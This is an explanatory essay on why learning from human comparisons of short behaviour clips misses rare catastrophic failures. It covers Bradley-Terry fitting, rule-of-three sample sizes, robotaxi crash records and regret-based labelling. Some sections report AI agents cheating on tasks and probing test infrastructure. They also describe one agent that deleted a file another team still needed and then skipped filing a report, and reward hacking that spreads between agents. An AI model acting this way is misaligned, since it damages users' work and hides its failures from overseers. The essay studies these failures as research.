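# Judging Risk from Short Samples of Behaviour: Human Comparisons and Rare Failures

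## How do short samples of behaviour become a training signal?

Learning from human preferences trains AI systems on tasks where nobody can write down exactly what good performance is. People compare pairs of short samples of a system's behaviour and choose the better one, and a training process turns their choices into a score that the system learns to raise. Developers use this method for chatbots, robots and software agents, and use the same kind of comparison to choose between finished systems. The method is less reliable when a system almost always behaves well but occasionally fails disastrously, because almost every sample looks fine.

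Two imaginary delivery robots illustrate the problem. The cautious one is slow, never crashes, and is worth 10 points per delivery. The other is smooth and fast and is worth 12 points per delivery, except that 1 delivery in 1,000 ends in a crash worth −10,000. Its average is therefore 0.999 × 12 − 0.001 × 10,000, or about 2 points per delivery, so the cautious robot is worth about five times as much. In this example, people who watch one uneventful clip of each robot prefer the smooth one 80% of the time. Their preference is correct for the clips they saw, because the smooth robot is worth 2 points more on an uneventful delivery.

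A *policy* is the rule, usually a trained neural network, by which an AI system chooses its actions; the two robots could be the same machine running two policies. An *episode* is one complete run of a task, here one delivery. A *clip* is a short recorded part of an episode, which a *rater* sees as video or, for software, as a transcript. A *comparison* is the rater's choice of the better of two clips or episodes. A *reward model* is fitted to many comparisons and scores behaviour, so that training can push a policy towards higher scores. *Tail risk* is the part of a policy's expected harm that comes from rare, severe outcomes. For the smooth robot it is 10 points per delivery (a thousandth of 10,000), which cancels most of what the robot earns, but an uneventful clip shows no sign of it.

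### The 2017 procedure

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method in its present form. Other groups had trained systems on human ratings and rankings for years, and this team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, took its way of asking questions largely from one of them. The team added scale, applying the approach to simulated robots that had to learn to run or hop and to seven Atari games. It blacked out the games' on-screen scores so that the policy had to learn from people what counted as good play.

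Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in its environment and produces recordings. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total score that the current reward model gives to its behaviour.
2. Software picks pairs of clips from those recordings and sends them to a rater.
3. A second training process refits the reward model to the choices collected so far, and the policy goes on training against the new version.

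The clips lasted 1 to 2 seconds, and raters took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer. They could choose a clip, call a tie, or say they couldn't tell. A tie counted half for each clip, and "can't tell" answers were left out of the data. Training took about 700 answers for the simulated robots and 5,500 for the Atari games. Each Atari comparison showed two clips of 25 time steps, so people saw at most 275,000 steps, about half of one percent of the 50 million the policy took. For the rest, the reward model's score was used in place of a person's judgment.

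Christiano and colleagues kept the clips short to use raters' time efficiently. They found that longer clips taught the reward model more per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, raters spent much of their time working out what was going on, so the team chose the shortest length at which viewing time grew in step with clip length. This choice makes sense if every second of behaviour is about as informative as every other, which is not true when crashes are rare.

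The software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, scored them with three separately fitted reward models, and sent raters the pairs on which the three models' predictions differed most. In principle, a rule like this could show raters strange behaviour more often than random selection would. But it can only choose from what the policy has already done, and in some tasks it did worse than random selection.

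The contractors who rated the clips had written instructions to pick the one "in which better things happen" and to judge only the events they saw. For Atari games, they were to ignore how the player had got into its situation. They were to treat a clip that began after the player's death as average play, and a clip that showed the death as definitely bad. These instructions are sensible for teaching a reward model what each moment is worth, since a rater who marked a clip down for an earlier mistake would be blaming the wrong frames. Under the same rules, footage of a delivery robot that starts one second after a crash counts as ordinary driving, and footage that ends one second before the crash may well count as good driving.

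Robot simulations and video games normally end an episode when the robot falls over or the player loses a life, and a policy can learn from that alone. Christiano and colleagues removed those signals so that they tested only human feedback. When real people did the rating, a failure could therefore shape the policy only through clips that someone had watched.

### From choices to scores

A choice between two clips is not yet a score. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and that works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. In words: every clip has a score, and the chance that a rater prefers one clip to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give an even chance, and the larger the gap, the closer the prediction comes to certainty. In symbols, for clips A and B with scores R(A) and R(B):

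P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

In the 2017 procedure, R(A) is the sum of the scores the reward model gives each moment of clip A. Fitting the reward model means adjusting those scores until the predicted probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, so a confident wrong prediction receives a large penalty.

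A preference of 80% for the smooth robot means odds of 4 to 1, so the fitted gap in its favour is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. The units are arbitrary, and *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) makes this explicit with a "temperature", a number that divides the gap and expresses how noisy the raters are. On an uneventful delivery the smooth robot is really worth 12 and the cautious robot 10, and a temperature of about 1.44 turns that gap into the 80% preference. If only what the raters saw were different, and they could somehow compare the true averages of 10 for the cautious robot and 2 for the smooth one with the same noise, the formula predicts that they would choose the cautious robot 99.6% of the time.

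Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, since people make slips at a steady rate even when the right answer is obvious. Under that assumption, predicted agreement can't exceed 95%, however large the gap in score. This is one of several points where the fit can lose information about how severe a crash was.

Labels also lack information about timing. As Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) point out in *PAWS*, a label on a clip constrains only the clip's total reward, and many ways of dividing that total among the individual moments fit the label equally well. Even when a rater sees the crash and votes against the clip, the reward model gets no information about whether the problem was the impact or the speed into the corner ten steps earlier.

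Raters are asked to compare samples, rather than give the crash a score of −10,000 outright, mostly because people are bad at scoring. Bewley and colleagues cite experiments in which people found relative judgements easier than absolute ones and made them more consistently, partly because scoring requires a rater to keep a scale in mind, and that scale drifts. Christiano and colleagues found the same, and on the simulated robots a reward model fitted to comparisons also worked much better than one fitted to exact scores. The drawback is that a comparison shows which sample the rater prefers but not by how much.

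In the 2017 procedure, both clips come from recordings of a single policy as it learns, rather than from rival products as in the robot example. Early on, that policy might drive cautiously in some episodes and fast in others. Raters prefer the fast, smooth stretches by 4 to 1, so the reward model learns to score them higher and the algorithm shifts the policy towards them. The dangerous robot results from a few thousand reasonable judgements of uneventful clips, without anyone choosing it over the safe one.

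### How people collect comparisons now

Robotics researchers still use clip comparison in nearly its original form. Taranovic and colleagues had ten people each judge 50 pairs of videos for each of two simulated tasks, pressing a button and opening a door. The videos in each pair appeared side by side, and the judges could not declare a tie. The researchers use segments of fixed length, 64 time steps in the main experiments, because they argue that people can't reliably judge long recordings.

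For language models, people usually compare two answers to the same prompt. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, these comparisons come from paid professional labellers, products that occasionally show a user two answers and ask which is better, and public sites such as Arena, where visitors vote between models. Many products also collect a thumbs up or down on a single answer. Labellers often grade their preference, from "slightly better" to "much better", but Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone discards these grades for training and keeps only which answer was preferred. In a conversation with many turns, the preference normally applies only to the last answer.

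AI systems now do part of this rating. Developers publish little about their preference data, so how much is unknown for the leading models. People still do some of it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists "preference selection" among the jobs the company gives to crowd workers.

Samples have grown longer for software agents, which may take hundreds of actions to finish a job. The benchmark in *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) consists of preferences between whole agent runs. Three AI judges score each run from 1 to 5, another AI pass reviews the cases where they disagree, and two human annotators check a subset. Researchers who compare finished agents have also started using longer samples. In *Video2World* (2026), three raters judged each pair of videos and had to play at least 90% of both, though this doesn't guarantee that they paid attention. In *GAMEGO* (2026),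 six hired experts played AI-built video games from beginning to end before choosing the better of two.

Someone who judges a whole run will see a crash that falls just outside a short clip, but will not see crashes that happen in other runs. An expert who has played one game to the end knows that game well but has seen only one product of the system that built it.

### Three different questions

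"Which is better?" can mean at least three things to a rater, and they call for different evidence.

| What the rater judges | What the rater sees | When the smooth robot's crash can count |
|---|---|---|
| A clip | One clip from each robot | Only if it happens on screen |
| A policy, from a batch of clips | Dozens or hundreds of clips from each robot | If the batch happens to contain it, or contains warning signs |
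| A policy, from a summary of its record | Counts or a written report, such as "1,000 deliveries, 1 crash" | If somebody recorded it and put it in the summary |

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) captures part of this difference. It sorts feedback by the stretch of behaviour it refers to: a single state, a segment, an episode, or the system's entire behaviour. Its example of the last is the owner of a household robot who has "no complaints about your work". It also separates feedback on things a person has observed from feedback on hypothetical cases. An opinion about risk is feedback on entire behaviour, and it is partly hypothetical because it concerns deliveries that haven't happened yet, whereas an ordinary comparison of clips covers only the behaviour a person has watched. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from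 Human Feedback* (2023) has classes for single steps, segments and whole episodes, but none for a judgement of a whole policy.

Judgements of short clips can be combined to rank policies, but each judgement is only about the behaviour in the clips. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven robot policies this way. Evaluators at seven universities ran two policies back to back, once each, on a task they chose, without knowing which was which, and then stated a preference. An extended Bradley-Terry model that accounts for task difficulty turned 612 of these preferences into a ranking. Evaluators also scored each run from 0 to 100 for progress on the task. A robot that does nothing scores 0, so one that breaks something cannot score lower.

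Atreya and colleagues also produced something close to the third row of the table. They had a language model read all the preferences and written comments on a policy and draft a report on its strengths and weaknesses, with links to the recordings as evidence. The reports were meant for researchers and did not affect the ranking. A rater who worked from such a report could in principle weigh a crash in another laboratory, if the evaluator there wrote it down and the language model included it in the report.

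Most preference data for robots and chatbots come from the first row. The rater says which clip or answer is better, and nobody asks how often or how badly the system that produced it goes wrong. Developers do ask people about this in other tasks. Anthropic's list of jobs for crowd workers includes safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which workers try to provoke bad behaviour, but it lists these separately from preference selection.

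## How many samples does it take to see a rare failure?

The smooth delivery robot crashes once in 1,000 deliveries on average, so any one delivery has a 0.999 chance of ending safely. If deliveries are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that two in a row end safely is 0.999 × 0.999, and each further delivery multiplies in another 0.999. For a failure rate p and n independent samples:

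P(no failure in n samples) = (1 − p)^n

With an average of one crash per thousand deliveries, a rater who watches 20 whole deliveries has a 98% chance of seeing no crash. That chance is still 37% for a rater who watches 1,000 deliveries and 13.5% for one who watches 2,000.

### The rule of three

In practice the crash rate is unknown, and a developer has only the record. Suppose a robot has finished n deliveries without a crash. The usual way to bound its crash rate is to look for the rate at which so clean a record would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

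n ≈ 3/p

By the rule of three, a developer needs about 3,000 deliveries without a crash to rule out a crash rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse with 95% confidence. The 95% means that a robot with a true crash rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass this test only 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a robot that passed is safe, which also depends on how many of the robots tested were dangerous.

Choosing between the two robots takes more than that. The smooth robot scores 2 points more on each safe delivery but loses 10,000 points per crash, so it is the better choice only if it crashes less than about once in 5,000 deliveries. Showing that takes 15,000 deliveries without a crash, or 2,500 hours of footage at ten minutes each. A single crash raises the requirement from 3/p deliveries to about 4.7/p. Good robots will often fail this test, too. One that crashed once in 10,000 deliveries would average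 about 11 points per delivery and be the better choice, but it would have only a 22% chance of completing 15,000 deliveries without a crash.

### What short clips do to the numbers

A ten-minute delivery contains 300 two-second clips. If the crash is visible in only one of them, a random clip from the smooth robot has a 1 in 300,000 chance of showing a crash, and the rule of three now requires 900,000 clean clips.

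Both 900,000 two-second clips and 3,000 ten-minute deliveries come to 500 hours of footage, but counting clips makes the sample look much bigger than it is. Three thousand clips without a crash amount to ten deliveries' worth of driving, so they rule out only crash rates above roughly 30% per delivery.

The early preference experiments used clips of 1 to 2 seconds, so they covered very little behaviour by this measure. The 700 comparisons for a simulated robot contained 1,400 clips, or 23 to 47 minutes of footage, about as long as two to five deliveries. If all 1,400 had been two-second clips of the smooth robot, the chance that at least one showed a crash would have been under 0.5%. For the 5,500 comparisons used for an Atari game, the same calculation gives just under 4%.

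The longer a failure stays on screen, the fewer clips raters need to see to catch it. A robot that lies on its side for the last minute of the delivery appears that way in 30 clips, which raises the rate to 1 clip in 10,000 and lowers the requirement to 30,000 clips. This helps only if raters penalise the robot for the aftermath of a failure, which the 2017 instructions for Atari clips discouraged. All these figures also assume that raters recognise every failure they see. If they notice only half, the sample has to be twice as large.

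### Many raters

Developers rarely rely on one rater. If 150 people each watch 20 different deliveries, they watch 3,000 in total, and there is a 95% chance that at least one of them sees a crash. The 3,000 deliveries contain three crashes on average, so about 147 of the 150 raters see nothing wrong and have no reason to suspect a problem.

The raters together then have enough evidence to reveal the smooth robot's risk, but no single rater does. A developer who asks every rater for a crash count and adds up the answers will find the three crashes, but will almost certainly miss them by asking which robot is safer and taking the majority answer.

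Pooling also works only when people watch different behaviour. Having three raters judge each pair of videos in *Video2World* made each verdict more reliable but did not add any videos. If all 150 raters watch the same 20 deliveries, the chance that nobody sees a crash is still 98%.

### Cars

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock estimated that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and for some purposes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the report, gives an example: to show with 95% confidence that the death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. The rule of three gives the same figure (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A hundred cars driving day and night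 at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and at the time no developer had logged much more than a million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before release.

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, has covered almost exactly that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. The record includes failures, so the simple rule no longer applies, but for most kinds of crash the comparison with human drivers is clear. Waymo's figures imply roughly 180 crashes with an injury, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, which is the 82% reduction the company advertises. For crashes with a serious injury or worse, they imply about 3 compared with 58. With so few events, the 95%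 interval is wide, running from about a fifth of the observed rate to almost three times that rate, but even the top of this range is less than a sixth of the human rate.

A lower death rate is harder to establish. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three over this distance, so a record with no deaths would only just reach 95% confidence. With one death, reaching it would take about 435 million miles. Waymo's headline comparison combines deaths and serious injuries, so the evidence from more than a quarter of a billion miles is strong for serious crashes taken together but much weaker for fatal crashes alone.

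TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) adds an independent study to the company's own analysis. Over about 50 million miles, the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

Waymo's record covers 271 million miles, which at 25 miles per hour is close to 11 million hours of driving. Nobody watched all of it. Waymo can count its crashes because a federal order requires operators to report them and because police reports record who was badly hurt. The record also didn't exist before release. The company uses a separate internal safety review to decide whether a version of its software is ready for the road, and later uses the crash statistics to check that review. A large fleet soon produces failures that raters would miss. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week. At the smooth robot's crash rate, a fleet that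 busy would have about 500 crashes a week, but a rater who watched 20 of its rides would very probably see none.

Even a long record covers only particular conditions. Waymo's human benchmarks leave out freeways, and the cities in its data get no appreciable snow. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three cars had driven into a construction closure and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to a pause and a round of fixes. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, a count of crashes would not include them, however many miles it covered. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the company's software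 and vehicles keep changing, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles.

Reimer's point complicates the use of the rule of three, because p is meant to be the failure rate of one fixed system. Under a strict reading, the count restarts at zero after every update. In practice, engineers carry old evidence forward by arguing that the new version is at least as safe as the last. This is often reasonable, but the argument needs support other than the mileage. The problem is worse in preference training, where the policy changes constantly and raters' clips come from many versions of it.

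### Agents that cheat

The failures that researchers can measure in software agents are much more common than car crashes, but a short sample still misses some of them. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

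The formula turns these cheating rates into what a rater could expect to see, with the delivery robot added for comparison.

| System | Failure rate | Chance that 20 runs show no failure | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth delivery robot | 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 85% | 373 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 43% | 72 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 19% | 36 |
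| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 2% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | practically zero | 4 |

Twenty runs are plenty to catch Gemini 3.8 Flash cheating, but nearly useless for telling GPT-6.2 Astra from an agent that never cheats. Astra's 0.8% cheating rate still means 8,000 cheating runs in every million. The rates are also uncertain. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the chance of seeing no cheating in 20 of its runs could be from about 20% to 79%.

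The table applies when each run uses a randomly chosen scenario. Gray Swan's score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a score of 0.8% could come from an agent that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Twenty runs of that one scenario would expose the cheating about 99% of the time, but no number of runs in the others would reveal it. For an agent like this, a developer learns more from trying many kinds of task a few times each than from repeating a few tasks many times.

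Instructions can change the failure rate as much as the choice of task does. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 runs individually. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed what was forbidden and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, although four models cheated more under a stricter prompt. Some of the cheating also changed form, with models searching the web for answers less and probing the test's infrastructure more. So a sample with no cheating under strict instructions doesn't put an upper limit on the rate for users who write looser ones, and a rater who has learned to spot web searches may miss the probing.

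The assumption of independence fails when agents work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and found that cheating spreads by example. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Failures then cluster, so a thousand sessions may provide far fewer than a thousand independent observations.

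Suppose agents cheat in 1% of sessions overall. If the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing no cheating in 1,000 of them is about 4 in 100,000. Now suppose the same agents work in 50 teams of 20 and, in the extreme case, each team either cheats as a whole or not at all. There are then only 50 independent observations, and the chance of seeing no cheating is 61%. Real teams fall somewhere in between, but testing agents one at a time doesn't solve the problem. Vaid found that among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

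## What happens to a rare catastrophe when comparisons become a reward?

Most people who watch the smooth delivery robot never see it crash. Suppose that some do, and that they watch whole deliveries, recognise every crash and vote against it, apart from an occasional slip. The reward fitted to their votes still favours the smooth robot, because the robot loses one comparison for each crash, and a lost comparison has the same weight whether it scraped a kerb or ran somebody over.

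### One score for each robot

The simplest way to use comparisons is to rank whole policies by single episodes. A rater watches one delivery by each robot and picks the better one. In 999 of every 1,000 pairs the smooth robot has an uneventful trip, and raters choose it 80% of the time. In the remaining pair it crashes. Say that raters still choose it 5% of the time, because they press the wrong key or mix up left and right. Its overall share of the votes is then

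0.999 × 0.80 + 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.79925

The smooth robot wins 79.9% of comparisons instead of 80%. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a lead of 1.382 instead of 1.386. It would take about a million comparisons to establish that the win rate is below 80%.

The cost of a crash doesn't appear anywhere in that calculation, so changing it changes nothing:

| Value of a crash (points) | True average of the smooth robot (the cautious one averages 10) | Share of votes for the smooth robot | Fitted lead of the smooth robot |
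|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 11.9 | 79.9% | 1.382 |
| −1,000 | 11.0 | 79.9% | 1.382 |
| −10,000 | 2.0 | 79.9% | 1.382 |
| −1,000,000 | −988 | 79.9% | 1.382 |

The votes favour the smooth robot unless it crashes in more than 40% of its deliveries. But at −10,000 points per crash, crashing once in 5,000 deliveries is enough to make it the worse robot.

Voting theorists know that an election in which people rank candidates can reject the one who would do the most good overall, because ballots don't record how much each voter cares. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, apply this idea to language models by treating each user's query as a voter and each strategy the model could use as a candidate. They prove that for any training method, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons gathered during training, there is some goal for which the result falls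 far short of the best available model. The possible shortfall grows at least with the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst case, and the shortfall will be smaller for many real goals. The strategies most at risk are what they call compromise candidates, such as the cautious robot, which do well across all queries but often lose on any single one.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for the effect in practice. Language models that reason step by step often backtrack, stopping to recheck earlier work. Most of this rechecking is unnecessary, but it makes the model more robust to its own mistakes. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, the researchers paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct answer that didn't, and had another model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, choose between them as a human labeller would. It chose the direct answer in a substantial majority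 of cases. Because both answers were correct, backtracking only made the answer longer, just as caution only adds time to an uneventful delivery. The rater was an AI, but people who compare two correct answers have the same reason to pick the shorter one.

### One score for each outcome

Reward models used for training are better than this in one respect. They score behaviour rather than robots, so a crash can have a low score of its own. Suppose the reward model has to score three outcomes. Put a cautious delivery at 0. An uneventful smooth delivery then scores 1.386, as before. Raters who compare a crash with a cautious delivery reject the crash 95% of the time, which is odds of 19 to 1, so the crash scores minus the natural logarithm of 19, or −2.94. The smooth robot's expected score per delivery is

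0.999 × 1.386 − 0.001 × 2.94 = 1.382

This lead is practically the same as before. The crash would have to score about −1,385 to cancel it. The correct score is even lower. On the scale that turns a 2-point advantage into 1.386, a crash is about 6,940 units worse than a cautious delivery, so the fitted penalty is too small by a factor of more than 2,000.

The Bradley-Terry formula estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently people express it. That is reasonable when raters hesitate because two options are close, as with two uneventful deliveries. But nobody hesitates over a crash, so the 5% of votes for it are mistakes. People make these mistakes at the same rate however bad the crash is, yet the formula treats them as evidence that the crash wasn't so bad. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example from chatbots. Nearly everyone prefers an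 answer without an obvious spelling error to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice. If both pairs produce the same near-unanimous vote, the formula assigns them the same gap in score.

More careful raters would raise the penalty only slowly, because it grows with the logarithm of the odds of a correct judgement. A penalty of 10 corresponds to one mistake in about 22,000 comparisons, and a penalty of 1,385 to one in roughly 10^601. If raters judged 1,000 crashes without a mistake, the rule of three would support a penalty of at least 5.8, and the smooth robot would need about a million deliveries to produce that many crashes. When the data contain no mistakes, the best-fitting penalty is infinite, so the votes set only a minimum, and the penalty's actual size depends on something else in the training process.

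In theory, raters could get round this by comparing a crash with something slightly less bad, then comparing that with something less bad again, until they reached an ordinary delivery. Differences in Bradley-Terry scores add up, so if raters chose the better outcome 95% of the time at each step, about 470 steps would be enough to reach 1,385. Earlier theoretical work showed that comparisons can be enough to find the best policy if raters become more consistent as the gap between scores grows, in exactly the way the formula assumes. On the robots' scale, though, this assumption requires raters to tell a loss of 5,000 points from a loss of 5,004 as easily as they can tell 10 points from 14. Zhao and colleagues object that developers mostly can't verify such assumptions. They also show that the guarantee fails under a similar version of the formula, in which the odds depend on the ratio of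 two scores rather than their difference.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only binary choices can always select the model its developer would most prefer. They also have data on how well the formula recovers strength of preference in practice. For more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers, five labellers stated how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. A model trained on those amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The test favours the model trained on amounts, and the payments were hypothetical. Still, if choices contained most of the information about strength, the gap should have been much smaller.

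### Can the reward model fill in what the votes leave out?

A real reward model is a neural network rather than a list of three scores, and it may generalise from the few crashes that raters have labelled. There is some evidence that networks can learn the strength of preferences by generalising across comparisons. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) opens with the same problem, a choice between a safe action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. In the study, small networks were trained on simulated choices in which the better item always won, so no single vote showed how much better it was. The gaps between the networks' scores still had a correlation of 0.53 with the true gaps. If A beats B and B beats C, a model that fits all the votes with one smooth function will tend to put A further from C than from B.

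Kaufmann and colleagues call what a model learns this way indirect and potentially unreliable, and propose using extra signals such as how fast people answer. They took their simulated values from randomly generated networks, a set-up with nothing like one outcome thousands of times worse than the rest. Nothing about fitting a smooth function to ordinary items would make it drop by 6,940 units at a crash.

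Generalisation would help much more if the reward model linked the crash to the fast corner just before it. The model could score every fast corner lower, including the harmless ones. But for each fast corner that ended in a crash, the training data contain 999 that ended well, and raters liked those. Unless the model can distinguish the corners that lead to crashes from the rest, its score for a fast corner will settle near the average of the raters' votes, which is favourable.

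A penalty of 2.94 is enough in some situations. The fitted reward would rank the smooth robot below the cautious one if the smooth robot crashed in more than 32% of its deliveries. It would also rank the smooth robot lower at the real crash rate of 1 in 1,000 if raters had almost no preference apart from crashes, choosing the smooth robot at most 50.07% of the time. So training with a reward model can remove failures that are common or that bring no compensating advantage. This probably explains part of the success of the early experiments with simulated robots, since an untrained robot falls over constantly and gains nothing by falling.

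Showing raters the clips on which several reward models disagree helps if the reward model hasn't yet learned that a crash is bad, but the gain is limited. Christiano and colleagues drew ten candidate pairs for each one they used, so selection could make crashes at most about ten times as common in the votes. Even with a crash in 1 pair in 100, the smooth robot wins 79.25% of comparisons and leads by 1.34. If the reward model scores outcomes separately, extra crash clips make the estimate of −2.94 more precise without making it larger. Once all the models agree that a crash is bad, selecting by disagreement no longer favours crash clips.

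### Allowing for mistakes

With the allowance that Christiano and colleagues made for 10% random answers, half of them wrong, the predicted chance that a crash wins becomes

P(crash preferred) = 0.05 + 0.9 / [1 + exp(penalty)]

This correction removes the false upper limit of 2.94 on the penalty. If raters choose the crash 5% of the time, the formula attributes all of those votes to random answering, so the penalty can be arbitrarily large. But almost any large penalty now fits equally well. With a penalty of 10, the crash should win 5.004% of the time. The correction also raises the smooth robot's lead on uneventful deliveries to 1.61, so reversing the ranking now takes a penalty of about 1,608, at which the crash should win 5.000% of the time. Distinguishing these two percentages would take around 110 million comparisons that each include a crash. Statisticians call a quantity unidentifiable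 when no amount of data can determine it, and for practical purposes large penalties are unidentifiable here.

The size of the penalty then depends on details of training such as regularisation, which discourages large weights in the network so that it doesn't fit noise. Among penalties that explain the votes almost equally well, regularisation favours the small ones. Christiano and colleagues adjusted its strength to keep the error on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the error on the training comparisons. That is a sensible target for ordinary behaviour, but crashes make up so little of either set that they barely affect this ratio.

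The team also rescaled the finished scores to an average of zero and a fixed standard deviation (1 for the simulated robots and 0.05 for the Atari games). Rescaling multiplies every score by the same number, so it can't by itself change which of two equally long recordings scores higher or restore a missing penalty. It would also make a correct penalty awkward to use. If the smooth robot's deliveries were scored at their true values and then rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, a crash would sit about 32 units below the average, and the 2-point difference between smooth and cautious driving would shrink to 0.006. A learning algorithm would have trouble detecting anything but crashes. Engineers therefore have good reasons to keep rewards within a narrow range. The standard Atari set-up goes further and cuts off every game reward at −1 and 1, so even a policy trained on the real score would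 not learn that some losses are much larger than others.

Two choices in the 2017 procedure could remove a crash from a reward model's training data. Each of the three reward models trained on its own random resample of the comparisons, which left out any given comparison about 37% of the time. For the Atari games, the software also kept only the latest 3,000 labels, so that the reward model would keep up with the changing policy. Raters gave 5,500 labels in total, so a crash among the first 2,500 would have dropped out by the end of training.

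### Clips that end before the crash

When raters see clips instead of whole deliveries, a risky act and its consequence can end up in different clips. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before the impact. In the second, the car escapes a nearly certain crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because the reward function penalises the scrape but has not yet penalised the speeding.

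Knox and colleagues call this total, the sum of the rewards for the moments on screen, the clip's *partial return*. The standard method assumes that raters compare clips by partial return. The brick wall example makes this assumption look worse than it is, because a policy in training collects the rewards for all its moments. If the moment of impact had a large enough penalty, the learning algorithm could eventually link that penalty to the speeding. But a penalty of about 3 units for an event that happens once in 1,000 deliveries gives the algorithm very little to learn from.

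Under the right conditions, a crash might not need a large penalty, because a wrecked robot also loses everything it would have earned later. Suppose a crash carries no penalty but ends the robot's working life. Over more than about 375 deliveries, the cautious robot then earns more in total, even though it earns 10 points per delivery and the smooth one earns 12. The policy would learn this without anyone having to judge how bad a crash is.

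For that to work, the training process has to register that the robot has stopped. In the 2017 experiments it didn't, because the team had removed the signals that would have shown this. Training also has to count rewards far enough into the future. Christiano and colleagues discounted future rewards with a horizon of about 200 steps for the simulated robots and 100 for the Atari games, or between 5 and 20 seconds of behaviour. A crash could therefore lose only a few seconds' worth of reward.

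The reward must also make carrying on worth more than stopping, and comparisons can't establish that. If you add the same constant to the reward at every moment, the difference in score between two clips of equal length stays the same, and so does every predicted vote, but the best policy may change. Knox and colleagues give the example of a robot that loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal. If the −1 is changed to +1, the robot does best by never arriving. Scores that average zero are risky because below-average driving has a negative score, and a crash that ended the episode would stop the losses. In tasks that can end early, Knox and colleagues found that reward models based on partial return did catastrophically badly without a workaround.

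Raters could also judge whole episodes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) takes this approach in its simulations, on the grounds that labels based on the partial return of short segments don't match what people prefer. But judging whole episodes makes it harder for the learning algorithm to identify which moments caused the result.

### Judging the decision instead of the outcome

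The alternative that Knox and colleagues propose is that raters judge *regret*, or how far each action falls short of the best one available. For a single step,

regret = (expected total from here with the best possible behaviour) − (expected total after this action, with the best possible behaviour from then on)

and the regret of a clip is the sum over its steps. Suppose that all the smooth robot's danger comes from taking one corner fast, which saves 2 points' worth of time and causes a crash 1 time in 1,000. The expected cost of the crash is about 10 points, so the regret is about 8 points. It is 8 points every time the robot takes the corner fast, whether or not it crashes.

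A rater who judges by regret votes against the smooth robot in clip after clip, even without seeing a crash. With the same 5% of slips, the fast corner scores −2.94, and the robot now receives that penalty on every delivery instead of once in 1,000. The cautious robot therefore wins easily, and the size of the penalty hardly matters because it has the correct sign.

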